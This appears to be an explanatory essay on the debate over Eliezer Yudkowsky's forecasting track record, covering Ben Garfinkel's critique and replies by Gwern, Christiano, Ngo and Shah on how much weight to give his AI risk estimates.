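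The nanotechnology forecast undermines this argument, because Yudkowsky predicted extinction in the same years. It was also part of the reason for his optimism about AI, since he thought a superintelligence was needed quickly to prevent a nanotechnology disaster. In both forecasts, a single technology would settle humanity's fate within a couple of decades, and he was among the few people who understood this. If he was biased towards forecasts of that kind, the bias could have remained when he went from hope to despair.

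However, we can't infer much about the next technology from one such failed forecast. The nanotechnology he feared has made little progress since, while AI has advanced rapidly.

### What changed in his reasoning

Yudkowsky kept one assumption after he changed his mind. In 2001 he expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent very quickly. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he still imagined a small team in a basement combining some deep new insights with published science to write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

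Garfinkel found four main reasons for this prediction in the debate. A person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte. The brain doesn't look very complicated compared with software such as an operating system. A small difference in architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind. Garfinkel thought these were weak grounds for such an extreme prediction. He was willing to accept that about ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system with human abilities. But the training might still need enormous computing power, so the project could be large even if the program were short.

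By 2022 developers had relied on huge amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had emphasised more than Yudkowsky had. The defender still expected abrupt progress, and claimed that Paul Christiano had judged Hanson's predictions especially bad. Christiano corrected him, saying that he had criticised Hanson's dates but thought the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many projects.

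Gwern, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work on the SL4 mailing list since about 2003, gave Yudkowsky more credit. Hanson had expected many specialised systems, whereas modern AI uses simple, general architectures that take a few dozen lines of code and work in many fields. This part of the record is mixed, and one of Garfinkel's complaints is less damaging than it sounds. He says Yudkowsky considered it plausible for economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky says this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process, after some years of slower development.

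Yudkowsky did change his standard for safety after 2002, and he now refused to proceed until he knew that a plan was safe. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that when he told other would-be builders how small a target they had to hit, they replied, "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?"

The new standard justifies stopping, but it doesn't justify near certainty that everyone will die. If nobody knows what a machine will do, that is a reason to be cautious and to doubt confident forecasts about it. To justify near certainty, Yudkowsky also needs to claim that almost every possible outcome is fatal, which is what he means by a small target. He did not hold this view in 1997, so the old errors don't refute it, and people have to judge it by the arguments for it.

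### A fair sample

Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. The effect of such a selection can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader considers two possibilities equally likely: Yudkowsky's confident predictions come true 95 per cent of the time, or they come true only half the time. Taken alone, two failures favour the lower figure by 0.5² to 0.05², or 100 to 1. But if they are the only failures among twenty independent predictions, the evidence favours the higher figure by

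(0.95¹⁸ × 0.05²) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,000 to 1.

Nobody in the discussion had a full count. The defender claimed he could write a more damaging post of the same kind about any other central figure in effective altruism. Another reader tried to extend the list with Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that all possible outcomes of a quantum event occur. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overconfident about this, but did not consider it part of a track record because nothing had since settled the question. The questions in Garfinkel's third, fourth and fifth examples are also at least partly unsettled.

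Yudkowsky's own confessions are no better as a sample. In the 2008 essays he chose to write about having underestimated the danger of AI, an error whose correction leads to his present view. He says much less about the failed dates and the nanotechnology forecast, which fit that story less neatly.

In reflections published after the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had chosen the examples that came to mind first and should have explained this. He also conceded that his central claim about deference was "importantly under-supported", because he had not weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's achievements. He said he might drop the example about coherence arguments, since two commenters had shown him a more favourable reading. But he stood by his view that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. One reader objected to his remark that this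 had happened "at each stage" of Yudkowsky's career, since both clear failures came from the same early stage.

### Credit for being early

Gwern argued that Garfinkel had left out the most important entry in Yudkowsky's record. In the 1990s almost nobody took the danger of AI seriously, and many researchers later came to agree with Yudkowsky that it was real. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, other people would have raised their estimates, but not to 50 per cent. The person would deserve credit for the warning but might still have been overconfident.

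Yudkowsky also shares the credit with Bostrom. Another commenter cited their December 1998 exchange, in which Bostrom, not Yudkowsky, held that a machine could be intelligent without being moral. That idea is now a basic premise of Yudkowsky's warnings.

### How much weight to give him

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. People who make no bold claims have no failures to list, and Ngo called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who does pioneering work. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers on the subject, and more useful for identifying which ideas deserve attention than for providing exact probabilities. But he agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident.

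Ngo's solution was to correct for this and then listen to him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind some research programme, and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. If one halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives him 30 per cent of the weight, the result is

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

That is about twice the 10 per cent one would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision.

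Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity has lasting value only if AI doesn't wipe it out anyway. If the chance of extinction from AI is 50 per cent, that work loses half its value. At 95 per cent it is worth a twentieth as much, and at 99.99 per cent a ten-thousandth. Shah had heard second-hand that 99.99 per cent was Yudkowsky's figure. Whether Yudkowsky's confidence is justified therefore matters a great deal to someone choosing between work on pandemics and work on AI risk.

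Forum users were still linking to Garfinkel's post in December 2025 and January 2026, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 2022 exchange about Soares applies directly to the book. One commenter pointed out that Soares entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached nearly the same estimate of the danger, so critics should examine his record too. Another replied that Soares's agreement was weak independent evidence, because someone who disagreed with Yudkowsky would probably not have become the head of his institute.
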